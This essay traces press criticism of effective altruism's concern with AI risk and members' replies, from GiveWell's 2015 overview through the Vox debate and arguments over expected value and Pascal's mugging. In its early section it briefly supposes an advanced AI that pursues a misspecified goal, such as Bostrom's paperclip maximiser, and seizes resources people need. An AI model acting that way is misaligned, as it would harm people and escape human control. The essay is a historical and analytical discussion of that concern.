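# Press criticism of effective altruism's concern with AI risk, and the movement's replies

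## Effective altruism, AI risk and the press: the background

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its founders settled on the name in 2011. Many members give to charities that provide malaria nets, medicines or cash in poor countries, and others campaign for farm animals. Some give priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among its main sources. Since 2015 journalists have criticized this concern with AI on several grounds, and members have replied, often on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site.

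### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

The moral argument behind the movement goes back to 1972, when the philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer asked readers to imagine passing a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Anyone would wade in, even if it meant muddying their clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries face much the same choice every day, since they could save lives abroad at little cost to themselves. William MacAskill, later one of the movement's founders, read the essay at 18, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical history from December 2023. The same article reports that saving a life in the poorest countries costs about 180 times less than in the United States or Britain.

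With a gap that wide, the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two young hedge-fund analysts, had trouble choosing where to donate. They belonged to a group of eight friends in finance who tried to research charities in their spare time but found little public information about what worked. Private foundations refused to share what they knew. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the two left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and founded GiveWell, which studies charities and publishes its recommendations.

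A second group formed in Oxford. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, decided in 2009 to give away a large part of his income. That November, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. It counted 64 members after a year, with pledges worth $21 million. By August 2026 it had 11,207 lifetime pledgers, according to its page *We’re a global community giving part of our income*. In 2011 MacAskill helped to start 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and is named after the hours in an average working life. The two projects then needed a legal parent organization, which became the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its page *About CEA* dates both the charity and the term "effective altruism" to 2011. According to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people chose the name by vote on 3 December that year.

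The large donations came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Good Ventures and GiveWell formed a partnership that took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion, and it had been funding AI safety (research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm) since 2015.

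The organisation had limited independence. For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Other donors have since added more than $300 million, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of it went to global health. The AI grants therefore seem to have come mainly from one couple's fortune, which is relevant when critics describe the movement as a network with a single funder.

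### Why some members ranked AI near the top

Coefficient Giving compares causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, which matters because the first funders usually find cheap opportunities that later ones do not. Tractability is how much progress additional money would bring. A terrible problem can score badly if thousands of people already work on it, or if nobody can do anything about it.

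GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) is the clearest early application of these tests to AI. GiveWell called it a "shallow overview" and warned that its staff had not vetted it to the standard of their charity recommendations.

The argument for the importance of AI risk begins with researchers' efforts to build machines that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. In a survey that GiveWell cited, many of them gave a 10% chance that machines able to carry out most human professions would exist within ten years, and a substantial chance within forty. Such a machine might be very good at pursuing whatever goal its makers had given it, and a goal that looks harmless could still be slightly wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is told to maximise a factory's output of paperclips and converts the Earth into paperclips.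 It is pursuing exactly the goal it was given, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, including those people need to live. GiveWell added that humans came to dominate other species largely through intelligence, and did most of the damage by competing for resources rather than out of malice. An AI far more intelligent than humans could dominate and harm them in the same way.

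The worst case is extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, give enormous weight to the loss of those future generations. Even without longtermism, the deaths of everyone now living would put AI near the top of any list of priorities, provided that the danger is likely enough. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, held that catastrophe was highly probable if nobody worked to prevent it, and accepted that effective altruists who disagreed should work on something else.

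GiveWell was less sure. It pointed out that nobody knew when such machines would arrive, that narrower AI might transform the world first, and that advanced systems might be tools that answer questions without acting on goals of their own. It also thought misuse by governments, for surveillance or war, could matter as much as loss of control.

Neglectedness was the easiest test to check because it could be measured by budgets. MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million for 2013. Together, the two established groups had a little over $2 million a year. GiveWell found three other organisations, at Cambridge, at Stanford and in Boston, all too new to have figures. Coefficient Giving described lead poisoning as badly neglected when it drew $10–15 million a year in philanthropy. The entrepreneur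 Elon Musk had just given $10 million for AI safety research, more than four times the two groups' combined annual income. The Boston organisation handling his gift, the Future of Life Institute, received over 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million.

The argument that AI risk is a neglected field is now dated. Quillette noted that by the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy alone had put hundreds of millions of dollars into reducing AI risk. The claim that the field is still neglected needs support from current figures.

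Tractability was the weakest of the three. GiveWell conceded that it was hard to know in advance whether any of the work would reduce the danger. But many machine-learning researchers had signed an open letter calling for more such research, and success on some of the proposed problems seemed "intuitively plausible" to GiveWell's staff and its two main advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. (Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) A serious worry was that if the danger lay decades off, researchers closer to the event would do the important work and early efforts would be wasted. GiveWell answered that a research field takes years to grow, that the danger might come sooner, and that some of the research would also help with nearer problems.

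A charity evaluator can count malaria nets and deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Coefficient Giving accepts that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is "less illuminating" for such goals, and relies more on qualitative comparison. Quillette saw a disconnect between the movement's "almost-neurotic focus on hard evidence" in some areas and its readiness to accept conjecture in others. That describes the difference in evidence fairly, but whether the difference is a fault depends on whether it is acceptable to prepare for a danger before anyone can measure it. Governments routinely do this for wars and pandemics, though not always well.

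### How the coverage changed

Reporters liked the founders at first. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Former Hedge-Fund Analysts Turn Attention to Charities* (2007) relayed a New York Times story about Karnofsky and Hassenfeld, both 26, who had given up six-figure incomes to grade charities. Dylan Matthews's *Join Wall Street. Save the world* (2013), a friendly feature in The Washington Post, described people who "earn to give" by taking well-paid jobs in order to donate much of their pay. He explained GiveWell's method by comparing a donation against malaria, which can save a life, with one to the New York City Ballet, which may improve "Swan Lake" but probably cannot save a life.

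Criticism in those years mostly concerned the givers' own lives. One commentator feared that Jason Trigg, a young trader in the article, was turning himself into a means and neglecting to "cultivate a deep soul". 80,000 Hours replied that if Trigg quit and stopped donating, hundreds of people would die of malaria, and that their lives were ends too. Both sides assumed that the money did good. That agreement broke down over AI. In August 2015 Matthews himself, by then at Vox, charged that a movement full of computer scientists had decided that computer science was the best cause.

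Press scrutiny of effective altruism grew as the movement's funding grew. On 17 October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* examined the movement's concern with distant generations and its richest new donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. He said he had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to earn money and donate 99% of it, and he planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year.

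In early November 2022, FTX customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The exchange could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Billions of dollars of customers' money had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. His charitable foundation closed, though many in the movement had expected large grants from it. A year later, a jury convicted him of fraud.

The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* collected harsh commentary from several columnists, including Eric Levitz of New York magazine, who described a movement in crisis with some of its institutions "suddenly broke". Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times thought the debacle revealed "nothing good" about effective altruism in principle or in practice. In 2024, after the movement had also been blamed for a boardroom crisis at the AI company OpenAI, The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t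 charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* described its public image as that of "a force of palace intrigue in the halls of Silicon Valley".

Even hostile writers approved of some of the movement's work. Quillette found "overwhelming evidence" that its efforts worked in many fields, and praised its record on malaria, vaccination and animal welfare, but suggested that its work on existential risk might be "an exalted waste of time and money". Many critics likewise approve of the movement's early charity and treat its concern with AI as a betrayal of that charity.

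### Six charges and three questions

Critics repeatedly make six complaints. Some allege self-interest, saying that people who worry about AI gain flattery, jobs, money or power from it. Others call the movement self-defeating, saying that its efforts have increased the danger, mainly by speeding up AI. A third objection is that the whole case multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous imagined benefit, which could justify almost any spending on almost any fear. A fourth is neglect, because money and attention for future catastrophes leave less for people who suffer now. Reporters in Washington have alleged that the movement's donors buy influence over government. Finally, some former sympathisers say that the movement misleads recruits by drawing them in with appeals about poverty and then steering them towards AI.

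These charges concern three separate questions: why people hold a belief, whether it is true, and what happens when they act on it. People often treat an argument for one charge as if it supported another.

Suppose a chimney sweep tells a homeowner that soot has blocked her flue and that the next fire could fill the house with carbon monoxide. He charges for sweeping, so he gains if she believes him, but he may still be right. He may also be honest and mistaken. Lowering a camera down the chimney will show whether the flue is blocked. Even if it is, he may crack the lining as he works and leave the house more dangerous than before.

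When readers have to take a source's word for a claim, its financial interest in the claim is a good reason to ask someone without that interest. Readers could look up the budget figures in GiveWell's 2015 overview, but they had to trust GiveWell's staff and advisers on the judgement that safety research would probably help. That circle was small. Luke Muehlhauser had left his post as MIRI's executive director that June and become a GiveWell research analyst, and GiveWell referred readers to his replies to sceptics. GiveWell disclosed the connection and said that he had not written the replies for it. The disclosure let readers discount his testimony, but it was no substitute for an independent check.

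The FTX fraud is evidence about how well the movement's leaders judged a donor and about the risks of depending on him, but not about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

The movement's effect on AI risk has to be judged against what would have happened without it. It deserves no credit for benefits, and little blame for harms, that would have come anyway. The charge that the movement defeated itself by increasing the danger also assumes that the danger is real. Someone who thinks the threat from AI is a fantasy can say that the movement failed by its own standards, but not that it made the catastrophe it feared more likely.

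## Vox, 2015: the charge that computer scientists chose their own cause

Dylan Matthews was already friendly to effective altruism when he attended his first EA Global, the movement's conference, held at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. He had written the 2013 feature on people who earn to give, and later a profile of Open Philanthropy. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalled that at the time he still thought of members as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people", who paid for nets against malaria and pressed companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

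Most of the people Matthews met at Google wanted to talk about AI. The main panel included Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Matthews called it the "most hyped event" of the conference, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). An organiser later said they had scheduled nothing else at the same time because they saw no demand for an alternative. The main room filled up, and people had to stand in the overflow room.

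Matthews's Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), was out by 11 August. He began with praise, crediting GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence and admiring the movement for taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. But he worried that the movement was "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and that its ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests" of those members. It had started with global poverty and was moving towards research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to AI. His explanation, which he said risked overgeneralizing, was that the computer science majors had "convinced each other" that research in their own subject was the best way to save the world.

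Matthews also complained that some members gave to "meta-charities", which recruit new members and donors instead of helping anyone directly. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, reprinted a passage in which Matthews warned that too much of this produces a movement that is very good at growing and not necessarily good at helping. Matthews also attacked the arithmetic behind the "rounding error" remark and wondered whether safety research might hasten the disaster it was meant to prevent.

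Other outlets repeated the line about computer science majors more than any other, but dropped its qualifications. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted it on 11 August without the words about overgeneralizing. A day later, Boing Boing (2015) wrote that computer scientists had apparently led the movement to rank "the coming AI uprising" above every other humanitarian effort. It also presented "a rounding error" as the movement's view of world poverty, though Matthews had attributed the remark only to some of the people he met.

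Matthews claimed that AI was growing as a cause within the movement because so many of its members were tech workers. Few members disputed that the movement had many tech workers, but they argued about AI's growth and about his explanation for it.

### Was AI taking over?

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought Matthews had overstated how much of the movement was concerned with AI. In *Figure/Ground Illusions*, Alexander (2015) cited a recent survey of 813 effective altruists, of whom 77 had donated to MIRI, the main AI risk charity listed, and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Asked which causes concerned them, respondents put global poverty first out of ten and AI fifth. Alexander thought that even these figures overstated the interest in AI, because the websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicise the survey. He also found that, of about thirty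 events on the conference programme, one was explicitly about AI and two were about existential risk more generally.

He argued that AI risk seemed to dominate the movement only by contrast, because the movement gave it an equal hearing while almost everyone else ignored it. He estimated that the world spent about $50 billion a year on global poverty and less than $5 million on AI risk. Someone who urged the next donor to give to AI risk might therefore mean only that it deserved more than a ten-thousandth of the total.

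The survey is good evidence that most members had not turned to AI. The count of events is weaker evidence, because it counts a talk in a side room the same as a panel with nothing scheduled against it and an overflow crowd. Alexander acknowledged that he had not been there. The worldwide budgets are irrelevant, since Matthews was describing the movement's priorities, not the world's.

Location may explain much of the difference. Committed members who worry about AI tend to live around San Francisco, where the industry is. The same team ran an EA Global in Oxford that August, and one participant who cared very little about AI recalled no such trouble. Matthews seems to have described his weekend accurately but generalised from an unusual sample.

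The same conference also included a talk in favour of poverty charities by Jeff Kaufman, a member of the movement, who published it as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). He said that American regulators would accept costs of up to about $9 million to prevent one death, while GiveWell's very rough estimate for malaria nets was $2,300 per life saved. Treating children for intestinal worms, he added, bought a year of healthy life for about $75. He called these figures embarrassingly low because they meant that rich countries had left such cheap ways to help unfunded.

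Matthews had also claimed that the balance was shifting, and a single survey can't refute that. A reader made this objection under Alexander's post, arguing that a takeover is a process, so AI could be taking over the movement while its share was still small. Alexander replied that people worried about existential risk had been there from the start. He guessed that their share was falling as the movement grew, but conceded that he had only one year of survey data. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recently given $1 million to the Future of Life Institute's programme of AI research grants and, in the previous week, $25 million to GiveDirectly, which works on global poverty.

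By those figures, poverty was still far ahead of AI risk in August 2015. But Open Philanthropy's later spending on AI risk shows that Matthews was right about the direction the movement was taking.

### Too expert or not expert enough

Ryan Carey, another member, had published a rebuttal by 12 August. On the charge of self-interest, he complained that critics dismissed people worried about AI as amateurs if they were not computer scientists and accused them of promoting themselves if they were. He thought the group was a healthy mixture. Bostrom had started as a philosopher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had wanted to build advanced AI and had switched to making it safe. Russell was already a professor of AI when he took up the issue during a sabbatical.

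Carey's examples show that the leading figures came to the subject by different routes, and that two of them had reason to find it unwelcome, because a researcher who decides that his own field may be dangerous creates an awkward problem with his colleagues. But Matthews had described the several hundred people in the audience, and three prominent careers are little evidence about them.

The complaint about amateurs and insiders is fair against critics as a group, since both dismissals circulated. It is less fair against Matthews, who had used only one of them.

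Alexander (2015) also pointed out in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that a hostile reporter could write the same article about farm animals, a cause Matthews cared about a great deal. The reporter could ask how effective altruists could worry about chickens while millions of families struggled on the minimum wage, and how they would ever attract anyone but white men that way. If a narrow membership discredits concern about AI, it also discredits animal welfare. Matthews would presumably have answered that the case for helping chickens rested on its own evidence. People who worried about AI could have given the same answer, and the argument would then have been about the evidence, as it should be, rather than the members.

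Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, published the fullest reply four months later, *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (Wiblin 2015). He gave three reasons to think that Matthews had the facts wrong, and a fourth to think that Matthews's argument would fail even if his facts were right.

Wiblin's first reason was that the early believers were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across disciplines. He had been studying genetics and economics when he began to worry. Computer scientists, he said, had been slower to start worrying about AI than people in neighbouring fields. He gave no figures, but he was describing the movement's early years and Matthews a crowd in 2015, so they could both be right. Three of the people Matthews remembers meeting that weekend illustrate the mixture: Chris Olah, who worked on AI at Google; Amanda Askell, who was writing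 a doctorate in philosophy; and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal.

A commenter under the essay suggested that Matthews should have written "math" or "math and philosophy" instead of computer science. That would have been more accurate, but it would not have removed the suspicion that people had chosen a cause suited to their own field. Some of the proposed safety work consisted of proving theorems, and mathematicians can overrate the value of their own methods as easily as programmers can.

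Second, Wiblin argued that the belief was unpleasant to hold. In the early days there was no clear path to a solution, and most people who worried about AI, himself included, thought they were not qualified to look for one. They did not feel like superheroes, and many became anxious and despondent. This is a real problem for the view that people adopted the belief because it was comforting. But a frightening belief can still flatter its holders by making them the few who have seen the danger. People who despaired completely were also less likely to attend a conference about saving the world, so Matthews would have met mainly those who thought they could help.

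Wiblin's third reason is that almost everyone he knew who was now especially worried about AI had first expected to work on another cause, such as poverty or factory farming. They already had a way to feel useful, which counts against the idea that programmers were looking for a problem that needed programmers. But this evidence comes only from Wiblin's own acquaintances, and changing causes can also raise a programmer's status. He may go from being one of thousands of people who fund malaria nets to one of a few dozen doing what his friends consider the most important work in the world.

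Wiblin's fourth reason was that a critic who discounts the experts because they have an interest, and everyone else because they lack expertise, has made his view "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement". If computer scientists were unconcerned about AI and the warnings came from chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors, nobody could accuse those people of promoting their own trade, but nobody would find them more persuasive either. Wiblin added that people who work near a technology are usually the first to notice its dangers. He would bet that physicists were the first to warn about nuclear weapons, and nobody thinks worse of the warning for that.

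This is correct but incomplete. A person's field is a poor reason to reject what they say about it, but computer scientists with no tie to the movement also know the subject, and they gain nothing from its ranking of causes. By Wiblin's own account, many of them had been resistant. Their opinion is the one worth having, especially when it changes. Some machine-learning researchers had by then signed the open letter asking for more safety research, which was better evidence for the movement's case than the agreement of any number of committed members.

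A reader who commented under *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* argued that experts' claims that the fate of the world depends on their field aren't strong evidence that they are right, though they aren't a sign that they are wrong either. Researchers in every field think it matters enormously, and they all sound alike to outsiders. The same reader doubted the nuclear comparison, saying that officials had not believed the physicists until shortly before Hiroshima and were convinced by demonstrations.

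### Money, admiration and who was in the room

A commenter on Wiblin's essay answered most of the charge, at least for 2015 and if self-interest means money. The commenter repeated Kaufman's point that computer scientists could make more money in companies than in safety research. OpenAI did not yet exist at the time of the conference. A programmer who wanted both wealth and a clear conscience was better off believing in earning to give, which let him keep a well-paid job and be praised for his donations. The commenter noticed that this invites a different criticism. Earning to give, which Matthews had described sympathetically two years earlier, suited the interests of well-paid young men in finance and technology at least as well as AI research did.

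Kaufman was a useful witness because he thought the people worried about AI were wrong and would have preferred the money to go elsewhere. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), he wrote that they had reached their view "thoughtfully and sincerely". He also doubted that they were taking much from the poor. He thought most of them would have spent the money on themselves without the movement, and that newcomers who gave more to poverty charities far outnumbered the few people who switched from Oxfam to MIRI. He offered no figures for this, only his impression as a well-placed observer.

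Sincere people can still be biased, however. Suppose a city wants residents to decide how to spend a bequest, and it holds the meetings at a rowing club. Most of the people who come are rowers. They weigh every proposal honestly and none of them would profit from the result, but they have all heard a lot about the river's condition and very little about the buses. They will probably vote to clean the river. The river may well be filthy, but their vote is weak evidence that it needs the money more than the buses do.

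Something like this could have happened in the movement without anyone deceiving anyone. One woman who attended the Google conference had an entry-level administrative job. At a meeting of the Seattle group, to which she belonged, someone had once asked whether everyone present was a tech worker, and she had kept quiet about being the exception. She pointed out that a $400 conference ticket could keep people away. She came home thinking that the danger from AI was more real than she had supposed, but she still thought Matthews was right about the members. She would not put money or time into reducing existential risk while millions of people were suffering now. This is only one case, but it suggests that a narrow membership may affect where people rank a danger more than whether they believe in it.

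In a movement that ranks causes, people who work on the top-ranked one gain standing, so those who might qualify for that work have a reason to like the ranking even if it brings them no money. People usually catch the errors this can cause when something shows them they are wrong, but Kaufman had told the conference that AI safety lacked such feedback. Someone could decide that a safe AI would need certain theorems, prove them and win mathematicians' respect. If the theorems were the wrong ones, nothing would reveal the mistake, and everything would "still seem like it's going well".

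Another commenter under Wiblin's essay read Matthews more charitably. Perhaps he meant that computer scientists, having decided that AI was dangerous, too readily assumed that the remedy was more computer science, when it might be lobbying or a change in society's attitude to the technology. If so, Wiblin's arguments about who first saw the danger mostly don't address the charge. The commenter replied that a few people were already doing other kinds of work, that it makes sense to do what one is good at, and that technical research may matter more here than it does for mainly political problems. Carey had said much the same in August, when he mentioned efforts to rally researchers and brief politicians. These answers are reasonable, but they don't show that the movement had the right balance between technical research and other work.

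Wiblin did not claim to have shown that AI was dangerous. He wrote that the failure of a bad argument against a belief is no evidence for the belief. He even suggested that people were more likely to be misled by a bias toward believing that they live at a decisive moment. Many people throughout history have believed this, and most of them were mistaken. But he saw biases in both directions, and he thought it unhelpful to accuse opponents of them without evidence of how large each one was. Neither he nor Matthews had such evidence, which would have required comparing how people inside and outside the industry ranked the causes after hearing the same arguments.

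### The movement's official answer

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism were more conciliatory than most of Matthews's critics. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, they called his article well worth reading and said that effective altruists needed to take his criticisms seriously. Several others contributed to the reply, but a footnote attributed its views to Hutchinson and her colleague alone.

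They conceded several points. They found "some truth" in Matthews's description of members as self-congratulatory and wrote that "we should fix that". They agreed that the membership could be more diverse, and said the Centre already employed someone full-time to work on inclusivity. They fully agreed with him about the "rounding error" remark, writing that dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was "not defensible". But they did not concede that the movement had lost its way. Members focused on AI were a minority, they wrote, and GiveWell and Giving What We Can still concentrated on poor countries. Just before the panel with Musk, the audience could have heard Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy.

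The Centre's reply did not address the charge that computer scientists had chosen their own cause, and it did not fully answer the remark about poverty. The Centre condemned the phrase and argued that helping the poor has lasting effects, since healthier people learn more, produce more and build more stable societies. That is plausible, and it gives even a longtermist a reason to care. But the people Matthews had quoted were making a comparison, and the Centre did not address their reasoning. Someone who believes that the survival of humanity is at stake can accept that better health has lasting benefits and still think them small by comparison.

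Some members thought the problem was more than an unlucky phrase. Under Carey's rebuttal on the EA Forum, one commenter wrote that poverty was being "increasingly marginalised and dismissed" as a cause, even though the movement still put it at the front of its publicity. He quoted another member's observation that people committed to poverty often seemed to be regarded as "incomplete or fledgling" effective altruists. The commenter had not been at the conference, favoured poverty charities himself and declined to say which organisations he had in mind, so outsiders could not check his account. But he was a member describing his own colleagues, and he had no obvious motive to embarrass them. If he was right, members were judging one another by the causes they favoured, and a newcomer who wanted to be taken seriously had a reason to prefer AI before hearing any argument for it.

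Journalists had attended the conference at Google on the record, meaning that they could quote what they heard there. Writing eleven years later, Matthews says that this changed for all later EA Globals "due to my actions", and that most effective altruists he knew thought the article very bad. Under the new rule, reporters needed permission to quote what they heard. The organisers may have had other reasons for the change, since people speak more freely when they don't expect to be quoted. But the article had accused the movement of talking mainly to itself, and the new rule made it harder for outsiders to hear what members were saying.

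## Vox, 2015: the argument from tiny probabilities

Matthews's Vox article also attacked the arithmetic behind the movement's interest in AI. When he raised doubts with people at the Google conference, they kept telling him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the danger from AI outweighed global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Ball reprinted this passage.

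The argument relied on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of ten lives, so it beats saving nine for certain. By the same reasoning, a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people can beat almost any alternative.

### Bostrom's estimate and the wizard

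Boing Boing reprinted Matthews's account of where such numbers come from. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone who lived up to 2015 will make up 0.0036 percent of it. Nick Bostrom's estimate is far larger, because he supposes that people might settle other solar systems and run copies of human brains on computers. He arrives at 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of 100 years each. (10^52 is a 1 followed by 52 zeros, and a probability of 10^-17 is one chance in 10^17.)

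Bostrom then gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and asked what it would be worth to reduce the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. His answer was "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20 lives. The figures that Matthews quoted actually multiply to 10^30, which is ten billion times larger. Matthews also made an error when he paraphrased the result as 100 billion more lives than preventing a genocide of a billion people would save, which turns Bostrom's ratio into a difference. Neither error affects the argument, since any of these results would far exceed what malaria nets can do, but that also makes the errors hard to notice.

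Matthews objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, which, multiplied by 10^52 lives, would save an expected 10^35 people and make the donation an excellent one. But it might cut the chance by only about 10^-65, which would save an expected ten-trillionth of a life. He had no faith that anyone could tell these two cases apart, which he thought the argument required.

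He also imagined a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a magic spell. By Matthews's figures, even a minute chance that the wizard is right means that your $10 saves an expected 10^32 lives, so you ought to pay. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, the problem that a tiny probability of an enormous gain can outweigh every ordinary reason in an expected-value calculation. According to the EA Forum's article *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky invented it in a blog post, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim hands over five dollars. Doubting him more doesn't help the victim, because the mugger can always raise the number.

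### Alexander counts the zeros

Scott Alexander thought Matthews could rule out the smaller probability. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, published on 12 August 2015, he counted it as 10^-66 and wrote that "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number".

To show how small it is, he described a laboratory that is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence. As the lead researcher reaches for the key, a tornado carries him off (a probability of 10^-12 in any given second). A meteorite hits him in mid-air (10^-16) and knocks him onto a roof, which terrorists then blow up (10^-15). A newspaper lands on his body, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders faced each other in the 2016 election (10^-4) and tied exactly (10^-2). The paper also prints the winning lottery numbers, which match the ticket in his pocket, and he had won the week before too (10^-16 for the two wins).

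Multiplying these probabilities gives 10^-65. So anyone who took 10^-66 seriously, Alexander wrote, was saying that this story was ten times likelier than a $1,000 donation helping to avert the catastrophe. He had miscounted slightly. Matthews multiplied his smaller figure by 10^52 and got 10^-13 lives, so the figure was 10^-65 and the two events are equally likely, which does not help Matthews much.

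Alexander then defended made-up numbers in general. He took an example from 80,000 Hours, which had estimated that a doctor adds about four years of healthy life each year by treating patients. If the doctor gave away 10% of a $150,000 salary, the money could buy 300 such years. The estimate for doctors is very rough, but even if it were fifty times too low, the donation would still add more healthy years. A guess can settle a question if every believable guess gives the same answer. Alexander thought Matthews had looked for a number that would undermine the case for AI safety without ever asking whether he could believe it.

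He added that a reader who really believed the chance was 10^-66 would still have to worry about asteroids. Astronomers can work out the yearly odds of a giant impact, which are far higher, and the argument about future people applies to asteroids too.

"Nothing is ever 10^-66" is an exaggeration, since a thorough shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order whose probability was about 10^-68. Alexander conceded the general point the following week on Slate Star Codex, writing that tiny odds are fine when a good model supports them, as with a lottery. He objected to people who state them without a model. In experiments, people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. He added that even a model can be wrong, and gave the example of bankers who calculated that their trading strategy had one chance in 10^135 of missing its targets in a given year, shortly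 before the financial crisis of 2007 ruined it.

Alexander's essay also responded to people other than Matthews. The Global Priorities Project had published an online calculator that let users enter their own odds of dangerous superintelligence within a century. Some complained that the lowest option was 0.01%, when they wanted one in a million. Alexander answered that to be that sure, they would have to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with predictions about the next hundred years of technology and get no more than one wrong. He cited a survey of leading AI researchers and multiplied their answers to get about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

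Citing the survey is a good reply to people who dismiss the danger outright. But the survey covered the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and Matthews had asked how much $1,000 could reduce that chance. The reduction has to be much smaller than the chance itself, and no survey can measure it.

### Who was making the argument

Alexander also wrote that the AI risk movement did not depend on this argument and seldom used it. MIRI objected to the argument in the same month, quoting Yudkowsky from two years earlier: "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". He reasoned that several technologies might transform the world, so if one of them had only a tiny chance of deciding humanity's fate, there should be another with a better chance to worry about instead.

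MIRI also traced part of the misunderstanding to the conference panel, where Bostrom had described people's chance of making a difference to AI risk as "low". Bostrom later explained that he had meant the chance that any one audience member would save the world, not the chance of a catastrophe. He compared the work to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

But Matthews was reporting what ordinary attendees told him, and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who had been meeting MIRI's supporters since 2007, had heard the same thing. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he recalled that most of them relied mainly on the claim that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity". For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them, although he knew that MIRI itself had always opposed such arguments.

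People still make this argument. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) quoted a recent version by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gave Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives a 0.01% chance of being right, assumed a 10^-20 reduction in the risk of extinction, and calculated an expected gain of 10^28 lives. Matthews was right that people in and around the movement reason this way, but he was wrong if he thought the case for AI safety depended on it.

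### Uncertainty, elections and aeroplanes

Ryan Carey's rebuttal argued that Matthews had arrived at such small numbers by treating deep uncertainty as if it were deep disbelief. Matthews had given a paragraph of reasons for scepticism: human-level AI might be impossible, intelligence alone might not let a machine dominate people, advanced systems might be mere tools, and nobody knew how to define a "friendly" machine. Carey answered each of these, but his main point was that they were reasons to be unsure, and that someone who is unsure whether a claim is true should put its probability somewhere near the middle.

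The arithmetic supports Carey. If a safety project succeeds only when five independent conditions are met, each with a 50% chance, its chance of success is about 3%. It would take about 56 such conditions to lower that chance to 10^-17, and 216 to lower it to 10^-65. But these odds are for a whole project or field. No one could reasonably put the chance that their own $1,000 will prevent human extinction anywhere near 50%.

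On how much one individual can contribute, Carey quoted Robert Wiblin, who had compared existential risk with elections. Wiblin put a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. He had never heard anyone say that a small chance of a large effect must be dismissed on principle, though many people doubt that campaigning is worth the effort because they think the candidates are too alike or the odds too long.

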